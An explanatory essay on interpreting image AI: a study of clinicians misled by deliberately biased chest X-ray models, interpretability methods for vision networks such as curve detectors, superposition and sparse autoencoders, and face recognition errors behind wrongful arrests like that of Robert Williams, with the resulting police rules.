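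Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* puts the clinicians' accuracy without any model at about 73%. The other figures follow from the changes that it and Healthcare Dive report:

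| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| accurate model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| accurate model with heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| biased model | -11.3 | about 62% |
| biased model with heat map | -9.0 | about 64% |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models. This difference was not statistically significant, though the result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The harm from the biased models was several times larger than the help from the accurate one.

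Here the maps worked as their designers intended, in that they depended on the model and showed that it was using bone to diagnose a lung disease. But the clinician had to notice that the colour was in an odd place, work out that bone density is related to age, and distrust the prediction. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "This prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have been a clearer warning, but a heat map can't express it.

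Neither experiment with users shows that heat maps made people trust a bad model more, although people often describe the danger as false reassurance. The maps made the dog-breed participants more hesitant, and the clinicians did slightly better with them than without. But people too often treated a worrying map as acceptable, and the 2018 study warned that viewers may see what they expect in a map that really just traces edges. Wan and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others, so a hospital can't assume either effect without testing its own staff.

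The survey also differed from hospital work. The clinicians judged written cases, nobody's health depended on their answers, and they had no chance to learn over several weeks that a model was unreliable. Staff with practice reading heat maps might do better, but might also stop looking at them.

### The case for heat maps in expert hands

Defenders of heat maps can accept most of these results and still argue that developers need the maps. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that engineers want explanations for debugging, while clinicians care about whether an output makes clinical sense. In its example, inspecting a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. That model used tabular data, but the same kind of inspection has worked for images. Adebayo and colleagues recount a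 well-known case in which an explanation method showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background.

A developer is better placed to use heat maps than a doctor with one patient. The doctor sees one map and has to decide within minutes, whereas the developer can look through hundreds and notice that many highlight the same corner. The developer can also test a suspicion by editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the text markers on COVID-19 X-rays. A false alarm wastes an afternoon of the developer's time, but it could lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

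The 2022 experiments support this use within limits. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a network relies on a visible signal to compute maps for images that contain the signal, and for the answer it is thought to favour. For example, a developer who suspects a hospital tag should examine tagged images in the "before puberty" group, because maps of untagged images are unlikely to reveal anything. Because the maps often highlighted a tag that did not affect the network's answers, it also makes sense to add the tag to other images and count how many answers change.

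If a developer suspects that a model relies on a visible object, editing that object in the image may be enough to test this, and the heat map mainly saves time by helping the developer choose what to edit. The heat map doesn't help with blur or scanner type, which the developer has to check by comparing error rates across scanners and hospitals.

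## Looking inside an image network, from InceptionV1 to vision transformers

A heat map can show that a network responded to the corner of an X-ray, but not whether a marker, a shadow or the brightness of the film caused the response. Some researchers look inside the network for the answer by working out what its individual units respond to. In a convolutional network, a unit is one filter, and its activity is the filter's output at a given position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours of studying such units, mainly in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds. Many units seemed to detect things a person can name, such as curves, wheels and dogs' heads, although the researchers had expected a mess.

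### Drawing the image that excites a unit

A heat map starts from a given image. Feature visualisation starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to make one chosen unit as active as possible:

new image = old image + η × ∂a/∂x

Here a is the unit's activity, x is the pixels, and η is the step size. The 3-by-3 filter from the chest X-ray example has weights of -1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Each step therefore darkens the left column of pixels and brightens the right one, until the left is black and the right is white. The middle column keeps its random values because it has no effect on the unit. The finished picture shows a vertical edge, which is what the filter detects. The filter's nine weights already show this, but a unit ten layers deep depends on far too many weights for anyone to work out what it detects by reading them.

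The picture is evidence of what causes the unit to activate, since the program changes pixels only to raise the unit's activity. But it shows only the most extreme case, and the same unit might respond mostly to something else in ordinary photographs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues to warn that feature visualisations can look compelling and still have little to do with the model's computation. A visualisation is therefore useful for guessing what a unit responds to, but other tests have to confirm the guess.

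### Ten units that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough tests, on ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. The researchers expected to understand the units within a week but spent months on them. Each unit responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The visualisations always showed curves, even when the researchers made the program produce varied pictures.

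To see what happens with real photographs, the researchers concentrated on unit 379. Many of the images that excited it most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing how active the unit had been. Images that strongly excited the unit reliably contained curves, but the weaker responses were harder to interpret. Weighted by the unit's activity, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. The researchers then visualised what had excited the unit in the remaining images and found faint curves in many of them that Cammarata had overlooked. They may well be right about these curves, but they were using the unit to correct the labels that were supposed to test it.

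Drawings avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what is in them. Some simple drawn curves raised the unit's activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, while colour and brightness had little effect. When the researchers gradually rotated an image, one unit became less active and the unit for the next orientation became more active. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activity by several standard deviations.

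The weights fit the same account. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. If the simpler detector has the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later detector activates when short pieces of curve line up in the right places. If the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights there are negative. In the next layer, units for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors.

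In the strictest test, the researchers used this account to build curve detectors, setting every weight by hand instead of training the network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the handmade and learned units respond in approximately the same way to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. This is much better evidence than a convincing picture, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced units that behave differently. Still, the match is approximate and covers only a handful of units, and Olah and colleagues accept that a curve detector may occasionally respond to something else.

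They also found similar curve detectors in three other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network), but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features.

### How wheels and windows become a car

Later layers combine simple units into more complex ones. One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. It takes input from earlier units and becomes active when windows appear in the upper part of its area of the image and wheels appear in the lower part. Researchers call such a group of connected units a circuit. A heat map might colour the whole car in a photograph, but the circuit shows which parts the unit responds to and how they must be arranged.

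Some circuits are more elaborate than they need to be. To detect dogs' heads, the network has separate units for heads facing left and right. Over three layers, each group suppresses the other, and then further units respond to both. The network could more simply have learned to detect any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

The layer right after the car detector, however, has no unit just for cars. The network spreads information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These images don't seem to share a hidden property, because the visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal separately.

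Such mixed units make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Someone who learned that unit 55 was active would not know whether the network had found a cat or a car.

### Three concepts in two units

Olah and colleagues explain mixed units by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units. Each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of activity across several units. The literature calls these concepts "features", but they aren't input variables like age or debt ratio.

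Suppose a layer has only two units and has to store three concepts: car, dog and clock. It can give them three directions that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for car, (-0.5, 0.87) for dog and (-0.5, -0.87) for clock. (In this example, units may have negative activity, unlike those in InceptionV1.) If a picture contains several of the three, their directions add up. A later layer reads how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each unit's activity by the concept's number for that unit and adding the products:

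| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Car reading | Dog reading | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| dog | -0.5 | 0.87 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| clock | -0.5 | -0.87 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| car and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as 0, it perfectly recognises each concept that appears alone. When a car and a dog appear together, both readings fall by half. When all three concepts appear, the activity is the same as for an empty picture. Storing concepts this way therefore works well only if they rarely appear together, as is usually the case for cars and dogs in photographs.

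No single concept describes unit 1, because all three affect it. The saving is much greater in a real layer with hundreds of units. A layer can have only as many directions exactly at right angles to each other as it has units, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Separating the mixture with a sparse autoencoder

If the concepts are directions, a program might be able to recover them from the mixed activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a common form:

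z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = MSE(x̂, x) + λ × mean(|z|)

In Sharma's study, x is the activity at one position in the image, a list of 768 numbers. The encoder, with weights W_enc and constants b_enc, turns x into z, a list of the strengths of 8,192 components. The decoder, with weights W_dec and constants b_dec, uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. MSE is the average squared difference between x̂ and x. The last term penalizes active components, and λ, here 0.01, sets the weight of the penalty.

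The penalty is needed because different mixtures can produce the same activity. In the two-unit example, the activity (-0.5, 0.87) could mean a dog at strength 1. It could also mean a dog at strength 2 plus a car and a clock at strength 1 each, because adding equal amounts of all three concepts doesn't change the activity. Both mixtures rebuild the activity exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the first. Another common version, TopK, has no penalty and instead sets all but the k strongest components to 0.

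The example is easy because the three directions are already known. A real autoencoder has to find thousands of them from examples, and they may not match the concepts the network uses. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which independently trained autoencoders could find different components, although taken together the components covered the same part of the network's activity. This resembles the Rashomon effect in boosted trees. A developer who finds a component for hospital tags should therefore retrain the autoencoder and check that the component appears again.

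### Whether people can interpret the components

In human tests that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2023, the units of larger vision models were no easier to interpret than those of smaller ones.

The components of an autoencoder may be a better choice than units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers: one trained on labelled photographs, and two widely used models called CLIP and DINOv2. For each layer, raters saw 640 displays of the images that most strongly activated a unit or a component, without knowing which, and judged whether they could interpret it, with "maybe" counting half. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the components easier to interpret than the units. Components in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, because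 some responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

The researchers then labelled about 6,600 components by hand. The early layers had components for colours, lines and curves. As in InceptionV1, the curve detectors together covered all orientations. Later layers had components for more complex things, such as the foreheads of various animals. Some findings were specific to transformers, such as an early component that detected L-shaped corners only if they fitted inside a single patch.

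A good rating means that people saw a pattern in the strongest examples. As with the clocks, they could have picked the wrong pattern. The rating also doesn't measure whether the component affects the network's answer.

### How much of the network the components reproduce

The 2025 study also built circuits out of components. For a given photograph, a program starts at the last layer and picks the components that matter most for the answer. It then goes back one layer at a time, picking those with the strongest estimated effect on the ones it already has. The estimate for an earlier component u and a later component d is

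importance = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u - u′)

Here m is the score for the class, and u′ is the median strength of u over the dataset. Suppose a graffiti component is 3 above its median, each extra point of graffiti adds 0.5 to a freight-car component, and each extra point of freight car adds 2 to the class score. The importance is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the first six layers mainly had components for green. Later layers had components for round shapes, then for round fruit, and the tenth layer had one that responded only to Granny Smiths.

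To test such circuits, the researchers measured how much of the class score remained when they kept only the circuit's components:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit - score with nothing) / (score of the whole network - score with nothing)

The score on 1,500 photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes, was 94.1% for the standard vision transformer, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Circuits of ordinary units reached only 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%, respectively. Randomly chosen components reached about 30%, so part of the score doesn't depend on choosing the right components.

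These figures are impressive, but they concern only the score for one class on one image at a time. A circuit can also include an "error" node, which stands for whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If such a node matters, the circuit may be faithful but not fully understandable. The researchers also switched off a circuit's components in one layer and measured the effect on its components in later layers. In the standard transformer, the later components lost 54.5% of their strength on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The connections therefore seem real, though a good part of the later activity has other sources.

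Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, put components into the working network instead. After the exchange of information between patches (attention), each layer of a transformer processes every patch separately in a small network called an MLP. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activity. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the output of layer j from the components of that layer and all earlier ones:

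ŷ_j = Σ_{i≤j} z_i W_{i→j}

ŷ_j is the predicted output, z_i contains the component strengths in layer i, and W_{i→j} contains the weights from layer i to layer j. Because the prediction is a sum, a researcher can see how much each earlier layer contributed.

The table shows how the accuracy of a 12-layer CLIP model changed when the transcoder replaced its MLPs. CIFAR-100, COCO and ImageNet-100 are collections of test images. The "summary token" is an extra list of numbers that collects information about the whole image and determines the answer.

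| What the transcoder replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| all layers, summary token only | 61.74% | 43.36% | 80.86% |
| last five layers, everything | 62.08% | 43.10% | 80.44% |
| last nine layers, everything | 54.84% | 41.34% | 75.36% |
| all layers, everything | 51.12% | 39.12% | 68.90% |

The transcoder explained about 90% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. Replacing all the MLPs with it still lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from about 80% to 69%, because each layer passes its small errors on to the next. With another version of the transcoder, on a model with smaller patches, accuracy fell only from 84.34% to 83.12%.

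The second row is less impressive than it looks, because the original MLPs still process all 49 patches that this model makes from a 224-by-224-pixel image. The network's own attention also remains in every row, so even a perfect transcoder would not explain how patches exchange information.

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested their explanations by intervention, but only for whole layers. When they removed the highest-ranked layer's contribution to the final MLP output, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. Keeping only the four highest-ranked contributions left ImageNet-100 accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.56%, but lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by more than a percentage point. A developer could learn from these tests which layers matter, but not whether the model relied on graffiti.

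### Removing a single component

Sharma tested individual components in a small study that grew out of a bachelor's project. The network, a modern convolutional model, distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder's reconstruction explained 99.78% of the variation in the activity of the network's last layer. Sharma selected eight components with recognisable themes, such as cabin windows, landing gear and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched its theme exactly. The one for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and its 50 strongest examples all came from Boeing 737s.

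For each component, Sharma took the 50 image patches that excited it most and tried two kinds of intervention. One blurred part of the image, and the other set the component to 0 inside the network at every position:

| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| blur the component's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
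| blur the component's patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| set the component to 0 | 0.098 | 0% |
| set a random component to 0 | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring shows that the components tend to mark important parts of the image, but a heat map can do that too. The comparison may also make the components look better than they are, because a random patch can fall on the sky beside the aircraft. The fifth row matters more for an explanation. Telling a user that the network recognised a biplane "because of the struts" would suggest that it needed the strut component, but removing that component never changed a prediction. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many components and positions, which seems likely. Removing groups of related components would be a better test.

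The 2025 study had more success removing single components, perhaps because it selected them for their estimated effect on the answer rather than for how recognisable they were. It examined seven classes of photographs for which earlier research had reported shortcuts. Freight cars, for example, often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one photograph of a freight car included a graffiti component. For each class, the researchers removed the shortcut component they had found in a single image, then measured how well the network could tell real members of the class from images with only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while the network's overall accuracy hardly changed (84.9% before and 84.8% after). An existing method that analyses all the training images of a class reached an AUC of 0.917.

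This goes further than a heat map because it identifies the shortcut, shows by intervention that the network used it, and partly corrects the network without retraining. However, the researchers knew in advance which classes had shortcuts. A developer who suspects nothing would have to look through circuits for many classes and notice that one of them relies on graffiti when it shouldn't. Spotting the problem is fairly easy with freight cars, but much harder with X-rays, where a component might respond to a texture that even a radiologist can't name.

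None of these studies explained or corrected a vision system in service. They used research models and public collections of photographs, so they don't show how well the methods would work on an X-ray device or a face recognition system. A hospital also couldn't try the methods on a device that gives it only a score, because they require access to the activity inside the network. The manufacturer, which has that access, could look for components that respond to chest drains or text markers, remove those components, and test the altered network on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images.

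## Face recognition and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020, but he was innocent. A face recognition program had linked an image from the store's video to his driver's licence photo. His was the first wrongful arrest involving face recognition in the United States to attract public attention. His lawsuit against the city put much of the investigation on record, including depositions published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024).

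### From a store video to an arrest

The police had only a blurry still from the video, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, and the Michigan State Police ran the search for them. Such a search returns a candidate list of the faces in a database that most resemble the one in the picture. An examiner then decides whether any is worth following up. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the lead in this case was Williams's licence photo.

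The police put the photo in a line-up with pictures of other men and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, and a detective asked for a warrant. The lawsuit alleged that the detective left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the evidence was. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

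The police had a computer match, an examiner's judgement and an identification from a line-up as evidence against Williams, but all three relied on his resemblance to the man in one poor-quality video.

### How a face becomes a list of candidates

A face recognition program finds the face in a picture and passes it through a neural network, much like those that read X-rays. Instead of a diagnosis, the network outputs an embedding, often a list of 512 numbers. The program has already computed an embedding for every photo in the database, called the gallery. It then compares the new picture, called the probe, with each of them. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

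cosine = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + ... + uₙvₙ) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the probe, a still of a thief, is (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The gallery contains three photos:

| Gallery photo | Embedding | Sum of products | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
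| a stranger who looks like the thief | (3, 0, 4) | 14 | 15 | 0.933 |
| the thief, ten years younger | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 9 | 0.889 |
| another stranger | (1, 2, -2) | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The lookalike comes first. With a threshold of 0.90, the program would return only him.

Police often search without a similarity threshold, so the program returns candidates even if the right person isn't in the gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition programs. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that in investigations, people usually review the most similar faces whatever their scores, while automatic gates need a high threshold because nobody checks each result.

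The scores are also easy to misread. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns that no such score is the probability that two photos show the same person. A program in Jacksonville, Florida, rated Jalil Richardson an "85 percent match" for a suspect, although he was at work 400 miles away at the time of the crime. The rating didn't mean there was an 85% chance that he was the suspect.

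### Larger galleries return more wrong people

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. If a program compares the probe with each of N people in the gallery, and the right person isn't among them, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match as

1 - (1 - FMR)^N

The expected number of false matches is N × FMR. For a false match rate of one in a million, this gives:

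| People in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A program that makes one mistake in a million comparisons will therefore return about ten wrong people from a gallery of ten million. A higher threshold would remove some of them, but the program would also miss more people who are in the gallery. The formula doesn't fit the significant minority of products that search in other ways, so NIST has to measure their errors directly.

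### Why nobody can say why two faces matched

The cosine of 0.933 in the example is the sum of 6/15 from the first number, 0 from the second and 8/15 from the third. This breakdown is exact, but it doesn't help a detective understand the match, because the third number doesn't stand for a feature such as the nose or the distance between the eyes. Training on photos of many people adjusts the network's weights so that photos of the same person get similar embeddings and photos of different people get dissimilar ones. This process doesn't give any single number a meaning. A developer could rotate all the embeddings in the same way, which would mix the numbers together but leave every cosine unchanged.

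A heat map could show which parts of the two faces raised the score, though such maps can be unreliable. Even a perfectly faithful map wouldn't show whether the match was right. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states that false matches occur mainly because two people's faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even with flawless photos. A map highlighting the eyes and mouth could be equally accurate for the thief and for his lookalike. Williams needed to know how many other people would have matched the still as well as he did.

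### What error rates reveal

The best programs rarely miss someone who is in the gallery when the photos are good. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in early 2023 a program from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its newest program came first in NIST's August 2026 results for mugshots and made over 40% fewer identification errors on border photos than the company's 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims, but slides by Patrick Grother of NIST also describe "broad durable gains" since 2017. He warns that customers may still be using old programs.

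These figures are a poor guide to how well face recognition works on a blurry still from a shop. NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining errors in its tests to ageing, facial injuries and poor images. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first on the list, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Poor photography can also affect some groups more than others, for example when dark-skinned faces are underexposed or a camera is at the wrong height for tall people.

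False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are good, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. NIST's December 2025 guide gives examples from searches of 349,746 people's border photos. With one program, a search for an East Asian woman who wasn't in the gallery returned a false match about 200 times as often as a search for an Eastern European woman. For West African women, one example showed a rate about 19 times as high. In the other examples, the rate was no more than three times as high, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the program.

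The make-up of the gallery explains part of this. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and more people of the same group means more chances of a false match. If false matches nearly always occur within a group, adjusting for group size lowers the factor for East Asian women to about 60 and raises the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50. Searching a gallery of mostly West African faces would therefore produce many more false matches than the factor of 19 suggests.

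A table of error rates can't give the chance that a particular match is right, because that also depends on whether the person in the still is in the gallery, which the police usually don't know.

### How the candidate list shapes the line-up

In a lawsuit for Robert Dillon, who was arrested in Florida, the ACLU disputes that a witness confirms a match by picking the same person as the program (quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, 2026). A wrong candidate resembles the offender because the program looks for similar faces. The police then fill the line-up with people who look like the candidate rather than the offender, so the candidate is likely to be the closest to what the witness remembers. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a line-up "rigged" and says that one contributed to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved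 this technology.

The argument is convincing because it doesn't depend on witnesses being careless. In the three-photo example, the lookalike scored higher than the thief's own old photo, and a witness with a good memory might also choose the lookalike. The known wrongful arrests can't show how often this happens, though, because cases where the witness rejected the candidate rarely become news.

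Examiners and detectives face the same difficulty. In Fargo, North Dakota, an officer compared surveillance video with Angela Lipps's driver's licence and social media photos, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The officer found a resemblance, which was to be expected because a program had already selected her photo for its resemblance to the person in the video. Lipps lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota. She spent months in jail before her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she had been shopping in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

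### What the Detroit police changed

After the arrest, the department wrote its first policy for face recognition, with three separate approvals for each lead, as it told Michigan Public in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The 2024 settlement went much further. The city paid Williams $300,000 without admitting liability and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. They are attached to the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024):

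- Officers may search only for suspects in robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, so the theft of the watches would no longer qualify.
- An arrest needs independent, reliable evidence beyond the match. A line-up identification added to the match isn't enough.
- Police need independent evidence before they hold a line-up at all. The line-up can't contain the photo from the search, and the witness must have seen the offender.
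- The officer running the line-up must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
- Any warrant request that names the person must include a report on the search, with the original probe, any edits and anything that makes the result less reliable.

The report must also state how many other photos of the candidate the gallery holds and when they were taken. This matters because if the gallery has four photos of a man and the search finds only the oldest one, the match is probably weaker than it looks.

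The department also had to audit every case since February 2017 in which a face search led to an arrest or a warrant, and notify prosecutors when there was no independent evidence. Officers can lose their jobs for breaking the policy. The number of searches has since fallen, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and one member of the city's police board welcomed the decline because she sees the technology as a last resort.

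### What the defence may inspect

Williams learned through a civil lawsuit how the search had worked, after the criminal case was over. A defendant still facing trial needs that information earlier. Francisco Arteaga, whom New Jersey prosecutors charged with an armed robbery in 2019, said he had never been to the state, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). Police had found him through a face search, and two eyewitnesses then identified him. In an opinion by Judge Mawla (2023), an appeals court ordered the trial court to give him the thirteen items he had requested, including the source code, the error rates, the edited versions of the probe, the full candidate list with scores, and the analyst's notes and training.

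New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed this in June 2026, ruling unanimously in *State v. Tybear Miles* that a defendant isn't automatically entitled to all thirteen items (Fasciale, 2026). Miles is charged with murder. An informant had recognised a man in a street video as "Fat Daddy", and the police ran his Instagram photo through a face search. Miles came eighth on a list of ten in one search, and five photos of him took the first five places in another. The State Police had no record of any request, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

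The court held that prosecutors must identify the software, its version, its known error rates, the database and the operator. They must also show how the software was used, including the probe image, any edits to it and the other candidates the search returned. Miles can use this information to challenge the investigation or to argue that one of the other candidates was the killer. To get the source code, he would have to show a particular need for it, and his lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

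This outcome gives the company's trade secrets some protection, as in the European credit cases, but the candidate list is probably more useful to Miles than the code would be. Arteaga's thirteen items included a list of the facial measurements, or "nodal points", that the system uses, but a network that compares embeddings has no such list. A defence expert would learn more from running the software again with a different still, or with the original still, before the police edited it.

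### Further arrests and two US rulings

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of bad face matches. The count includes only cases that became public, so the true number may be higher. Richardson, the man with the "85 percent match", spent 86 days in jail and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor. But Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that police showed to the witness and the witness's brother.

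Federal judges have ruled differently in lawsuits over such arrests. In 2025 one dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). A carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up after a face search. In November 2026 a judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

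The two rulings may be compatible, since Osorio's complaint accuses the detective of relying solely on the match. If so, a line-up could protect an officer from liability even when it only repeats the program's mistake. Osorio's case also shows the limits of internal rules, since his complaint says the local police policy already treated matches as leads only.

### The case for the technology

The strongest figures police have for face recognition come from its live use, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police reported that more than 470,000 people walked past its cameras during a six-month trial in Croydon. According to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, the trial led to over 170 arrests and one false alert, which didn't result in an arrest. The force also credits the trial with a fall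 in crime, although other things may have changed in Croydon at the same time.

Arrest rates vary a lot between forces. Croydon had roughly one arrest for every 2,800 faces scanned. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, about one for every 15,600, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. As with Amsterdam's fraud model, the error rate also depends on the denominator. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites figures from Western Australia's police, who reported eight wrong alerts among more than 905,000 scanned faces, or 0.0009%. But there were only 209 alerts, so about 4% of them were wrong, and an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs this second rate.

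A live search is also easier to check than the search that led police to Williams, because the police already know whom they want and an officer can compare the person in the street with the record on the spot. Even so, in 2024 the London system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

Police can use face recognition on recorded images to identify an unknown person, which can give an investigation its only lead. UK police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month. At the Metropolitan Police, software made 2,126 of the 10,431 identifications from suspect images in the year to March 2025, and people made the rest, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). The figures come from Mike Neville, who founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces and thinks the force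 should invest in staff instead. They don't show how many of the software's identifications people could have made, or how quickly.

### New rules in the United Kingdom

Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged London's policy on live face recognition, but the High Court found in April 2026 that the policy set sufficient legal limits. The government still plans a law specifically on face recognition. In November 2026 it announced that police would need grounds to believe wanted people may be in the area before they deploy cameras. Independent tests would have to show that the software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that a new regulator could pause deployments, and IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* adds that this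 could involve a court injunction. The Home Office is also considering live face recognition for immigration enforcement. Twelve rights groups want stricter limits, including approval of each live deployment by a judge or another independent authority, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. The announced rules for live cameras wouldn't have helped him, because the arrest followed a search of recorded images. Thames Valley Police said officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest, but acknowledged in writing that bias in the software may have contributed to it. The government plans to give forces a newer program for such searches in 2027. That program did well in independent tests of accuracy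 and bias and should make fewer mistakes, but it will still sometimes return a lookalike. Detroit's rules would have required the police to have other evidence against Choudhury before arresting him.
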